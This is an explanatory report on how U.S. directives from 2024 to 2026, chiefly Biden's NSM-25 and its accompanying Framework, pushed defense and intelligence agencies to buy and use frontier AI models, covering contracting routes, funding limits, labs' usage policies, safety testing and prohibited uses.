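# U.S. directives on the use of frontier AI by national security agencies, 2024 to 2025

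## How a federal directive becomes a purchase of AI

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, two U.S. administrations told the country's defense and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose systems near the best performance of their time. President Biden did so in a national security memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. The Trump administration used executive orders, guidance to agencies and the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop frontier models and are known in the field as labs.

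This report asks how the Biden and Trump approaches differed, and how far the directives drew the labs toward defense customers when the labs also had commercial reasons to go there. Both answers depend on what a directive can do. A directive cannot pay a company, and several more steps are needed before an analyst has a working model. It may still have an effect before anyone buys anything, because suppliers can see from a public order to adopt AI what a large buyer intends to buy.

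### The directives and their force

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. It has the force of law if it rests on a power granted to the president by Article II of the Constitution or delegated by Congress, as the attorney Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), written for the research arm of Congress. A presidential memorandum can be just as binding. Richards found no clear difference in substance between the various forms, only in title.

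The names of national security directives change with each administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Biden's "National Security Memorandum" and Trump's "National Security Presidential Memorandum" are the same kind of instrument. Many of these documents stay classified for years, but NSM-25 was mostly public, with a classified annex.

| Instrument | Issuer | Force | Example |
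|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Binds agencies, within the president's legal powers | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
| National security memorandum | President | Same as an executive order; may be partly or wholly secret | NSM-25, October 2024; NSPM-11, June 2026 |
| OMB guidance | White House Office of Management and Budget | Binds agencies, but mostly stops short of national security systems | Memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 |
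| Action plan | White House | Recommends | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Department directive or strategy | Secretary or agency head | A directive sets rules for the department's own staff; a strategy mostly sets aims | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises how agencies spend and manage. Its AI guidance is based on statute as well as presidential authority, since Congress required such a memorandum in the AI in Government Act of 2020. An action plan has no such basis, so agencies follow it when their leaders want to, or when a later order or memorandum makes its recommendations mandatory. A plan can still influence purchases. When the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, announced discounted access to ChatGPT in September 2026, it presented the deal as support for the AI Action Plan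 and two OMB memoranda, without noting that only the memoranda were binding.

Even binding directives bind only officials. Biden's Executive Order 14110 ended with a clause that denied outside parties any right to enforce it against the government, so a company or an advocacy group could not sue over a missed deadline. (Courts can still review what an agency does to carry out an order.) Whether an agency meets its deadlines therefore depends a good deal on how closely the White House follows up. Directives stay in force when a new president takes office, but the new president can generally revoke them with a signature.

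None of these documents provides money. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that the Constitution forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and that officials cannot use their other powers to compel a payment Congress has not funded. *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the manual on spending law from GAO, Congress's audit office, states, "Only Congress may grant budget authority." Executive Order 14110 accordingly applied "subject to the availability of appropriations". A president who wants agencies to buy AI can direct money Congress has already provided, within the purposes Congress attached to it, or ask Congress for more. Where a directive rests on a statute, Congress can still refuse to fund it or attach conditions to the money.

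### Executive Order 14110 and the memorandum it ordered

The order to write NSM-25 came a year before the memorandum. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI across the whole government, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.8 gave White House staff 270 days, until late July 2024, to submit a proposed national security memorandum to the president (Federal Register, 2023). The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems and AI for military and intelligence purposes.

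Section 4.8 also set out much of what the memorandum had to contain. It had to give defense and intelligence agencies guidance on the "continued adoption" of AI, along with specific practices for testing it and managing its risks where it might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, in some contexts, of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI. Anyone in the industry who read the order in 2023 could see that a directive on military and intelligence use was coming, which matters for judging whether labs reacted to NSM-25 or had begun to move before it.

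A separate memorandum was necessary because of section 10.1 of the order. That section set up OMB's guidance on AI and told the General Services Administration to make commercial AI, including generative AI, easier for agencies to buy, but its last paragraph excluded AI in national security systems and left that subject to the memorandum. Biden declared in the opening lines of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, that it fulfilled section 4.8 of the order.

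Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25 stemmed from that order but was a separate directive, so it remained in force until June 2026.

### Why national security systems have separate rules

A national security system is a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, or other work critical to military and intelligence missions. Systems that handle classified information also count. NIST, the federal standards agency, reproduces the statutory definition, which excludes routine business systems such as payroll, finance and logistics.

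The separation is older than the current AI policy and comes from the law on information security. For most of the government, OMB oversees security policy and the Department of Homeland Security administers it. Under the U.S. Code, most of those powers do not apply to national security systems, though OMB keeps a role in checking compliance. For defense and intelligence systems, the Code delegates OMB's powers to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. This keeps classified systems under officials who already control access to them and answer for the missions they serve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps this division, again assigning defense systems to the Secretary of Defense and intelligence systems to the Director of National Intelligence.

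OMB's AI guidance makes the same distinction. In April 2025, Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, issued the main memorandum on agencies' use of AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. A footnote points agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09. The footnote lists these only as examples and does not mention NSM-25, which was in force at the time. The companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exemption, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

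The exclusion depends on the system, not the agency using it. OMB's rules can apply when the Pentagon uses a commercial model to answer questions about payroll, but not when it uses the same model to sift intelligence reports. Safeguards for the latter have to come from a presidential memorandum or from the department itself. For the most sensitive uses, replacing NSM-25 therefore mattered more than a change in OMB guidance would have.

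Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts national security systems and any use within the intelligence community. Public evidence about those uses therefore comes largely from contract notices and from statements by the labs and the agencies.

### From requirement to use

A purchase begins when an office states a requirement, such as a tool that summarizes foreign-language reports, and finds appropriated money it may lawfully spend to meet that requirement. A directive can prompt the office to write the requirement or give it higher priority.

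The office then needs a contract vehicle, the legal form of the deal. One ordinary route is the Multiple Award Schedule, a list of vendors that already hold contracts with the General Services Administration. Any agency can order from these vendors, and the route suits a finished product such as an office chatbot.

For newer technology, the Pentagon often uses an "other transaction" agreement, a binding contract that is not subject to many federal procurement laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists three permitted uses: research, prototypes, and follow-on production of a successful prototype. Officials can skip the formal request for proposals and choose companies based on short white papers and oral pitches. The agreements are also exempt from federal cost accounting standards, which many commercial firms find burdensome. If a prototype costs more than $500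 million, or certain follow-on production more than $100 million, Pentagon leaders must determine in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives and inform Congress.

Prototype agreements suit AI labs well. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a project can qualify for one if at least one "non-traditional defense contractor" participates significantly, and a lab that has done little military work can fit that description. A successful prototype can also lead to a production award without a new competition, so a modest first agreement may be worth much more to a lab than its initial payments.

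Other transactions are faster because they avoid rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. The Pentagon must still use competitive procedures as far as practicable, but a losing company has fewer places to protest, because GAO generally hears only complaints that an agency used this type of agreement improperly, and the courts' jurisdiction is unsettled. The Pentagon's use of other transactions still grew from 496 actions in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, before either president issued directives on frontier AI.

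After a contract is signed, an official must accept the system's security risks in writing before anyone can use the model, a step called an authorization to operate. Civilian agencies share reviews of cloud services through the FedRAMP program. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified up to secret. Top secret work needs separate networks and approval. Vought's April 2025 memorandum asked agencies to update their authorization processes where AI required it, but the defense and intelligence chiefs are responsible for doing this for national security systems.

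Accreditation is slow and expensive for a young company, and many labs reach government users through other companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run accredited government clouds and can offer a lab's model on them. A contractor such as the data-analysis company Palantir can build a model into software that an agency already uses. The government's contract may then be with the cloud provider or the contractor, and the lab may not appear in the main contract record. Counting only a lab's direct contracts can therefore understate its defense business.

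### Ceilings, obligations and payments

News reports on government AI deals usually give the ceiling, the most the government may pay under the contract. The obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far, and the outlay is the cash it has paid.

USAspending, the government's public database of federal awards, gives the example of an agency that signs a $10 million base contract with three optional extra years at $1 million each, for a ceiling of $13 million. If the agency commits the full base amount at signing, the obligation is $10 million, and the outlay is zero until it pays a bill. The obligation rises to $11 million if the agency takes up one option. If it takes up none, the remaining $3 million is never obligated.

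The announced value of an agreement can far exceed the money obligated at the time. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced the Pentagon's first 2025 agreement with an AI lab, a prototype agreement with OpenAI valued at $200 million. It recorded an obligation of $1,999,998, or about 1 percent of that value.

Such gaps between a contract's ceiling and its obligations are lawful and common. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from committing more money than Congress has made available, so they often fund a large agreement in pieces. They also don't have to reach the ceiling. GAO's *Application of Bona Fide Needs Rule to Severable Services Task Order* concluded that an agency whose contract limited its obligation had no duty to fund the order up to its full potential price. The obligated amount is therefore the better measure of what an agency has committed to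 buy, though the ceiling is fair evidence of what it might buy.

### What a lab's usage policy can forbid

Labs publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models. These commonly restrict uses such as weapons development or certain kinds of surveillance. A usage policy binds the government only when the contract incorporates it. The restrictions may also apply to an agency that buys through a cloud provider or contractor, if the reseller's terms include them.

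A contract can allow an agency fewer uses of a model than the law does. Suppose a statute allows an intelligence agency to analyze a certain set of communications, but the lab's policy forbids using its model for that kind of surveillance. The agency then has no contractual right to use that model for the analysis, even though the analysis is legal. If it does so anyway, the contract may entitle the lab to suspend service. A lab can also impose technical limits by training a model to refuse certain requests or running filters that block them.

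An agency that finds a lab's usage policy too restrictive can negotiate an exception or take its business to another lab. It can also insist on an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for anything legal, even if the lab's usage policy prohibits it. The president can use a directive to tell agencies which terms to demand, but the directive does not itself change a lab's policy. A lab that wants the contract has to decide whether to accept the terms.

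## October 2024: what the Biden memorandum ordered agencies to do

NSM-25 runs to nearly 40 pages and deals mainly with frontier models. It mostly passes over the narrower AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, as Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston pointed out in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The buying provisions therefore concerned a fairly small group of suppliers, some of which had little experience of government work.

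### The argument for speed

In section 1 of the published memorandum, Biden wrote that national security institutions had pioneered radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion, but that recent advances in AI had come mostly from outside government. Private companies held much of the computing power and expertise behind those advances. He saw little sign of a slowdown, since algorithms and chips were improving and investment and training data were growing. He warned that the government risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it did not act with "responsible speed" to use AI.

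Section 1 also says that a general-purpose model might do a number of jobs for which agencies had been using separate, custom-built tools. Agencies could then share the model, provided they also reorganized their data and computing. Several of the later orders are based on this idea.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's assistant for national security affairs (APNSA), presented the memorandum to military and intelligence professionals at the National Defense University on October 24, 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) described AI as unusual for its speed, its uncertain direction, and the leading role of private companies. Some experts had told him progress would accelerate, and others that it would soon level off. He wanted a policy that worked either way. Faster adoption arguably fits that aim, because the experts who expected a plateau also thought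 applying existing models would matter most.

Sullivan worried most that rivals with weaker models might put them to use sooner. The United States could have the best team, he said, and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, illustrated the problem with hypothetical figures in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of expert comments on the memorandum. If the best American labs were 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese competitors but the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the lead would be worth little. Scharre gave no source for these figures.

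Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed that the memorandum named no military applications that the most advanced models would make possible. He saw potential uses in decision-making and logistics but considered them largely unproven at the time. The memorandum did not cover smaller models that run on drones and other hardware, though these models had many applications.

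A reporter raised a related objection in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), held the evening before the release. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had just warned that commercial models made too many errors for national security work and might expose Americans' personal data. The officials did not dispute the errors, but replied that agencies would have to accredit any system before using it and that adoption was still at the stage of pilots and experiments. They described adoption more cautiously than Sullivan did in his speech, though the two accounts are compatible.

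Sullivan also argued that safeguards would speed adoption. He said officials hold back from using a system when they are unsure whether it is safe or reliable, and he compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. An official on the press call said agencies experiment less when they do not know what the rules allow. This was part of the reason for the 2024 Framework, published the same day, which listed prohibited and high-impact uses. Allen and Goldston found the argument plausible, since government staff often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they have never heard of. Neither Sullivan nor the officials cited any measurement of the effect.

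### Three objectives, and one about use

Section 2 sets three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing AI.

Most of the measures under the first objective concerned the AI industry rather than the government's own use of models. Biden told agencies to help skilled foreigners come to the United States, to speed up permits for data centers and their power supplies, and to protect AI companies from foreign spies. These measures could help the companies even if they sold nothing to the Pentagon. A provision closer to procurement required the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when they built or renovated computing facilities and, where appropriate, to design the facilities to run frontier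 models.

Section 4 covers the second objective and contains the orders on adoption. On the press call, an official summarized them as directing agencies to "gain access to the most powerful AI systems and put them to use". The public text is less direct. Its stated policy is to "act decisively" to enable the use of AI, and the tasks it assigns concern procedures for buying, approving and sharing it. It sets no budget or quantity, and no deadline for an agency to have a frontier model running. According to the officials, the classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries.

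### New rules for buying

Biden said in subsection 4.1(d) that agencies needed to get better at working out and stating what they required from AI, and that AI companies with little government experience needed an easier way to work with the government.

To remedy this, subsection 4.1(e) gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 30 days, until November 23, 2024, to set up a working group in coordination with OMB. The group had to consult the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who oversees the security of national security systems across the government. It had until May 22, 2025, 210 days after the memorandum was issued, to send written recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which is responsible for the main rulebook on government contracts.

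The group was to recommend ways to buy AI faster while keeping checks on safety, as well as objective measures of whether a system was safe and secure. Its recommendations also had to simplify the process enough for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. Competitions were to give priority to vendors' technical capability and encourage systems that work together. Agencies were to share AI as widely as possible, although those with special legal authorities or missions could keep their own policies.

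The provision on contracting teams was probably the most useful one for AI labs, because a young AI company may have no one who knows the procurement rules, while a large defense contractor employs many such people. But the council only had to "consider" proposing amendments to the rulebook, so everyone involved could meet their deadlines without changing any rules.

The reform was also less necessary for the "other transaction" agreements the Pentagon was already using for prototypes, because the rulebook does not cover them. The Pentagon could sign its June 2025 agreement with OpenAI whether or not the working group had finished.

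Subsection 4.1(e) also directed the Pentagon and ODNI to seek regular contact with AI companies, defense companies and investors, with no end date, so that officials would know what was coming to market. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology firms, held an industry event on December 5, 2024. The CDAO said leaders at the event recognized how much early and recurring revenue matters to companies new to defense. The event was the kind of contact Biden wanted, but the two offices were already working with industry, so his memorandum may not have prompted it.

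At the National Defense University, Sullivan went further than the memorandum. He said faster AI adoption would mean "dramatically reimagining" how the government buys, tests and fields technology, according to Federal News Network's *Sweeping AI memo directs potential acquisition changes*. He cited Ukraine as a model because it was adopting AI quickly during its war with Russia. He also praised Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field new systems fast, but wanted that speed to become routine, not limited to special initiatives.

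Sullivan also said that enterprising people in the military services had previously done some of this work in a patchwork way. Now, he said, the government had a framework that amounted to "a demand signal to industry", a public indication of what it intended to buy. DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* quotes the phrase, which does not appear in his prepared speech.

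The memorandum showed AI labs that defense and intelligence agencies wanted the newest models soon after release, but it did not specify how many they would buy or at what price. Like the 2023 order, NSM-25 depended on appropriations, and Sullivan used part of his speech to ask Congress to fund its requirements. He reported strong bipartisan signals of support, but these did not guarantee funding.

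Allen and Goldston listed American AI companies as one of the memorandum's four main audiences, along with federal agencies, allies and adversaries. OpenAI published a statement on national security the day the memorandum was released. But many technology companies did not need persuading to work on national security. Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that they were more engaged in it than ever and had been "clamoring" for the Pentagon to speed up its policies. Probasco also thought that the process for licensing generative AI was still too slow and that too few service members had seen what it could do. If Probasco is right, the government's difficulty buying AI was at least as big an obstacle in late 2024 as any reluctance by companies to sell it.

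Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the government had less influence over the labs than over traditional defense firms, which depend on it as their main customer. The labs were selling mostly to private companies and foreign governments, and they largely governed themselves. A defense contract might be attractive to a lab, but it was unlikely to be its main source of income.

### Approval and shared use

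Subsection 4.1(g) directed every agency that uses AI on national security systems to speed up the "responsible approval" of AI for those systems and the accreditation of systems that contain AI. Such authorization often delays commercial software.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to review their legal and policy rules with AI in mind. One problem was that companies train models on enormous datasets, which may include personal information about Americans that an intelligence agency could not freely collect. Other problems were that AI was hard to use across separate classified compartments, that models tended to give inaccurate answers, and that there were barriers to sharing models with allies.

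Subsection 4.1(k) required the Pentagon and ODNI to issue guidance allowing agencies to research, develop and buy general-purpose AI jointly instead of buying similar products separately. Several agencies could then use the same model while keeping control of sensitive data. Sullivan said in his speech that the new models could do far more than older, narrower tools but cost much more to train and run, and that sharing computing would lower the cost.

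This aim partly conflicted with the effort to bring in more suppliers. Simpler contracting lets more companies compete, while a shared purchase gives the winner access to several agencies at once. Chilukuri warned that common technical standards could tie the government to particular models and developers. That would hurt competition and make it harder for agencies to switch to a better model, which could appear within months.

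The memorandum set no deadline for the faster approvals or the shared purchasing, which agencies were to pursue "on an ongoing basis". The firm dates in section 4 applied mostly to setting up groups, writing recommendations and issuing guidance. In enforcing the memorandum, the White House would have found it much easier to check whether a committee existed than whether accreditation was getting faster.

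The memorandum also ordered the chief AI officers of 11 agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA, to form an AI National Security Coordination Group by December 8, 2024. The group's work could include developing a faster process for acquiring, validating and delivering AI.

### Who tests the models

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, a small office within NIST that was about a year old, the government's main point of contact for labs on safety testing. One official on the press call described the memorandum as the institute's formal charter. The institute was to test frontier models before and after release, with the labs' consent, and had already signed voluntary agreements with companies. When a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make such commitments binding, an official mentioned continuing talks with Congress and said the memorandum was about the government's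 own commitments.

By April 22, 2025, the institute was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would assess whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions by itself, or automate the creation of other models with these abilities. The institute also had to issue guidance for developers on managing such risks by the same date. NIST had already begun this task, releasing a first draft of guidance on misuse in July 2024.

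The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. The NSA had until February 21, 2025, to develop rapid classified tests of a model's ability to aid cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, was to seek the ability to run similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies had 30 days after completing a safety evaluation to share the results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed.

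Subsection 3.3(d) made the agency considering a model, not the institute, responsible for evaluating whether the model was suitable for the government's own national security use. The agency could run its own tests, including before the model's public release.

Biden gave no explicit reason for the division, but there are good ones. The institute's tests measure what a malicious person might do with a model. An intelligence agency choosing a tool for its analysts needs to know whether the model summarizes their reports accurately and is secure on their networks. Testing this may require classified data and knowledge of the mission, which a civilian office in the Commerce Department would not normally have. The agency is also responsible for what happens if the tool fails, and the law already puts defense and intelligence systems under separate officials.

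A lab that wanted its model on a classified network had to satisfy the agency's own tests and accreditation requirements, because a good result on the institute's voluntary tests did not amount to approval for defense work.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET doubted that the institute could do everything asked of it, because it was fully or partly responsible for eight products due within a year but lacked significant funding and staff. The memorandum also left unclear how the institute and expert agencies such as the NSA would divide the work. Shea-Blymyer thought companies might complain to the institute when a government buyer rejected their products, even though the institute had no say in such decisions. Caleb Withers of CNAS was more positive, noting that NSM-25 called for a lasting ability to test models, while the 2023 executive order had included many one-time reports.

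### Deadlines across two presidencies

Biden signed NSM-25 less than two weeks before the presidential election. He was not a candidate, so a new president would take office 88 days after the signing, whoever won. Only the 30-day and 45-day deadlines fell within Biden's term, and the 90-day tasks came due two days after it ended.

| Due date | Day | Task |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2024 | 30 | Pentagon and ODNI set up the procurement working group |
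| December 8, 2024 | 45 | Chief AI officers form the coordination group |
| January 20, 2025 | 88 | *Trump takes office* |
| January 22, 2025 | 90 | White House staff and ODNI review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI |
| February 21, 2025 | 120 | NSA develops classified cyber tests; agencies identify AI training for staff |
| March 23, 2025 | 150 | Pentagon studies sharing AI with allies; NSA director issues minimum cybersecurity guidance |
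| April 22, 2025 | 180 | AI Safety Institute pursues tests of two models and issues guidance; departments issue their own AI rules |
| May 22, 2025 | 210 | Working group sends its procurement recommendations |
| July 21, 2025 | 270 | AI Safety Institute reports on its tests; departments report on all their tasks |
| October 24, 2025 | 365 | Coordination group reports on shared AI systems |

This timetable left the most important work to people who had not written the memorandum. Chilukuri wrote the day after its release that any deadline past January 20 would depend on the next administration. Allen and Goldston expected a Harris administration to continue most of Biden's AI policy. They thought a second Trump administration might cancel some provisions but keep others, since Trump also wanted to compete with China in AI. After the election, the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National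 Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) noted that Trump had promised to rescind the 2023 executive order, but that the memorandum's future was still open. The companies Covington advises on such rules could not yet know whether the new buying procedures would survive.

### What agencies did

The clearest early result was a joint task force on testing, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the AI Safety Institute announced on November 20, 2024. Its first members came from the Pentagon (including the CDAO and the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and assess risks together in areas such as nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S.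 Government Taskforce* explicitly linked the task force to the memorandum.

TRAINS also outlasted Biden's term. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies.

In late 2024, ODNI also issued interim guidance on how intelligence agencies may acquire and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products are built. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* explained that, under the guidance, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or accesses it in a way that the general public cannot. Acquiring a model does not necessarily mean acquiring its training data, although this depends on the facts. Rules that long predate these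 models restrict how intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans, so buying a model would be much harder if every purchase counted as collecting all its training data. Hunton described the guidance as a response to both the 2023 order and NSM-25.

The Pentagon's largest visible step was launching the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell on December 11, 2024, to speed up the delivery of frontier models across the department. The cell was part of the CDAO and worked with the Defense Innovation Unit. It would test promising technology in short experiments, decide whether it was useful and could be expanded, and then buy it more widely through existing procurement routes.

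The Pentagon planned to spend $100 million on the first efforts, from research funds for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* gave the breakdown:

- $35 million for four pilots with frontier AI;
- about $40 million for generative AI contracts under a small-business program;
- $20 million for computing and protected test environments on commercial clouds;
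- about $5 million for quick experiments with users.

Two of the pilots were for warfighting and two for administration, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. They were to run in 90-day increments. Radha Plumb, head of the CDAO, would not say when any of the technology would be ready for general use, because that depended on how it performed. More than half of the money was for small businesses and cloud computing, so labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic could expect to receive only a modest share directly.

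Plumb said the cell would carry out the recommendations of Task Force Lima, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had set up in August 2023 to study generative AI. The task force examined hundreds of possible uses, sorted them into 15 areas and, as AFCEA, a defense communications association, reported, recommended that the Pentagon keep running rapid pilots. That work began 14 months before NSM-25 and before the executive order that called for the memorandum. The cell appeared seven weeks after NSM-25 and did much of what it called for. The memorandum may have helped the cell win support inside the department, but the Pentagon would probably have created something similar without it. The cell also survived the change of president. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, a page that uses the Trump administration's name for the department, still describes it as leading the deployment of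 frontier models.

There appears to be no public record of the procurement working group's creation, its recommendations due in May 2025, or the coordination group's report on shared systems due that October. Officials may still have followed the orders, since the memorandum did not require them to publish these documents and the departments' progress reports went to the president. But the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council would have had to propose any resulting rule changes publicly, and no such proposal has been linked to the working group.

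Analysts had expected procurement reform to be difficult. Allen and Goldston credited the White House with choosing the right problems, including hiring, contracting and cybersecurity approvals, but added that these barriers were long known and agencies had struggled to remove them. Chilukuri thought calling for change in a memorandum was much easier than achieving it in agencies that often resist reform. Biden had 88 days left in office, and reform would take years of pressure from senior leaders.

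Later evidence suggests they were right to be doubtful. GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect and share lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed, according to HSToday's *GAO: Agencies Must Strengthen AI Procurement Practices by Capturing Lessons Learned*. When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, he gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their procurement processes to bring in advanced models quickly, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

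## October 2024: the limits placed on agencies' use of AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied NSM-25, set out what agencies could not do with AI and the precautions they had to take before using it for other sensitive work. Allen and Goldston pointed out in their CSIS analysis that the Framework applied to all AI in national security systems, while NSM-25 applied mainly to frontier models. The Framework therefore also covered tools that agencies had been using for years. OMB's rules governed the rest of the government's AI.

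One reason for having two documents was to make the limits easier to change. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of second-ranking officials, could amend the Framework without a new presidential memorandum. Sullivan promised regular updates, since new capabilities and legal questions might emerge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, approved of the arrangement in a set of expert comments published by the law and policy site Just Security. But it also made the limits easier to loosen. In the end, Trump's June 2026 memorandum replaced NSM-25 and offered no comparable framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.)

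The Framework bound only agencies and set no rules for how companies must build or test models. Under a footnote, outside parties had no right to enforce it against the government. It could still affect labs through their agency customers. Before putting a commercial model to high-impact use, an agency had to document the general origin and quality of the model's data. If it could not see the data, it had to get an adequate description from the supplier. Covington expected NSM-25's requirements to affect companies that support national security systems. A lab could still set a usage policy stricter than the Framework, and the Framework gave agencies no power to override that policy.

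### Prohibited uses

Agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things. Most of the prohibitions had a condition or exception.

| Agencies could not use AI to... | Condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | Applied only if this was the sole basis |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applied only if unlawful |
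| Disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar traits | Applied only if unlawful |
| Detect or infer a person's emotional state | Allowed for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff |
| Infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data | Applied only if AI relied on biometrics alone |
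| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry | AI could still inform the decision |
| Issue reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output | Allowed with a sufficient warning to readers |
| Remove the human from decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons | Covered actions "critical" to informing and executing the president's decision |

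Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the nuclear rule repeated a position the administration already held. The rule still allowed some use of AI in nuclear command, such as helping to analyze warning data, as long as a person stayed involved in the critical steps. Allen and Goldston thought the subject had probably come up when U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, so Beijing may have been part of the intended audience.

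Critics found the list narrow. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected to the word "solely" in the first prohibition. They argued that an agency that wants to monitor a protester can usually cite another reason, and Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded similar restrictions this way. The rules on free speech and discrimination were even weaker because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

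The other prohibitions went beyond existing law. For instance, an agency had to leave the final immigration decision to a person even if no statute required it. Venkatasubramanian was encouraged that the list included emotion detection, despite the exception. Officials could waive the precautions for high-impact AI but not the prohibitions. They therefore could not waive the testing and trained oversight required for casualty estimates, which were conditions of the prohibition itself.

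### High-impact uses

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. These included risks to national security, international norms, civil liberties, privacy and safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

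- tracking or identifying people in real time, by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- deciding a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country;
- activities on OMB's civilian list, such as social media monitoring, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or had a bearing on immigration;
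- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally become weapons;
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, where it might malfunction, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone.

Some subjects were on both the list of prohibited uses and the list of high-impact uses. For example, an agency could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, but AI could strongly influence an official's decision if the agency took the precautions for high-impact uses.

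The list did not mention software that recommends targets to a commander overseas, unless the software tracked people by biometrics alone. The general definition probably covered such software, because its output could be a principal basis for a lethal strike, but that was for the agency to decide. On the White House press call, a reporter said the military was using Maven, a Pentagon AI program, to support strikes in the Middle East, and asked about the safety of AI targeting.

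### Precautions for high-impact AI

Agencies had until April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term, to begin following minimum practices before using high-impact AI. The practices applied to both new and existing systems.

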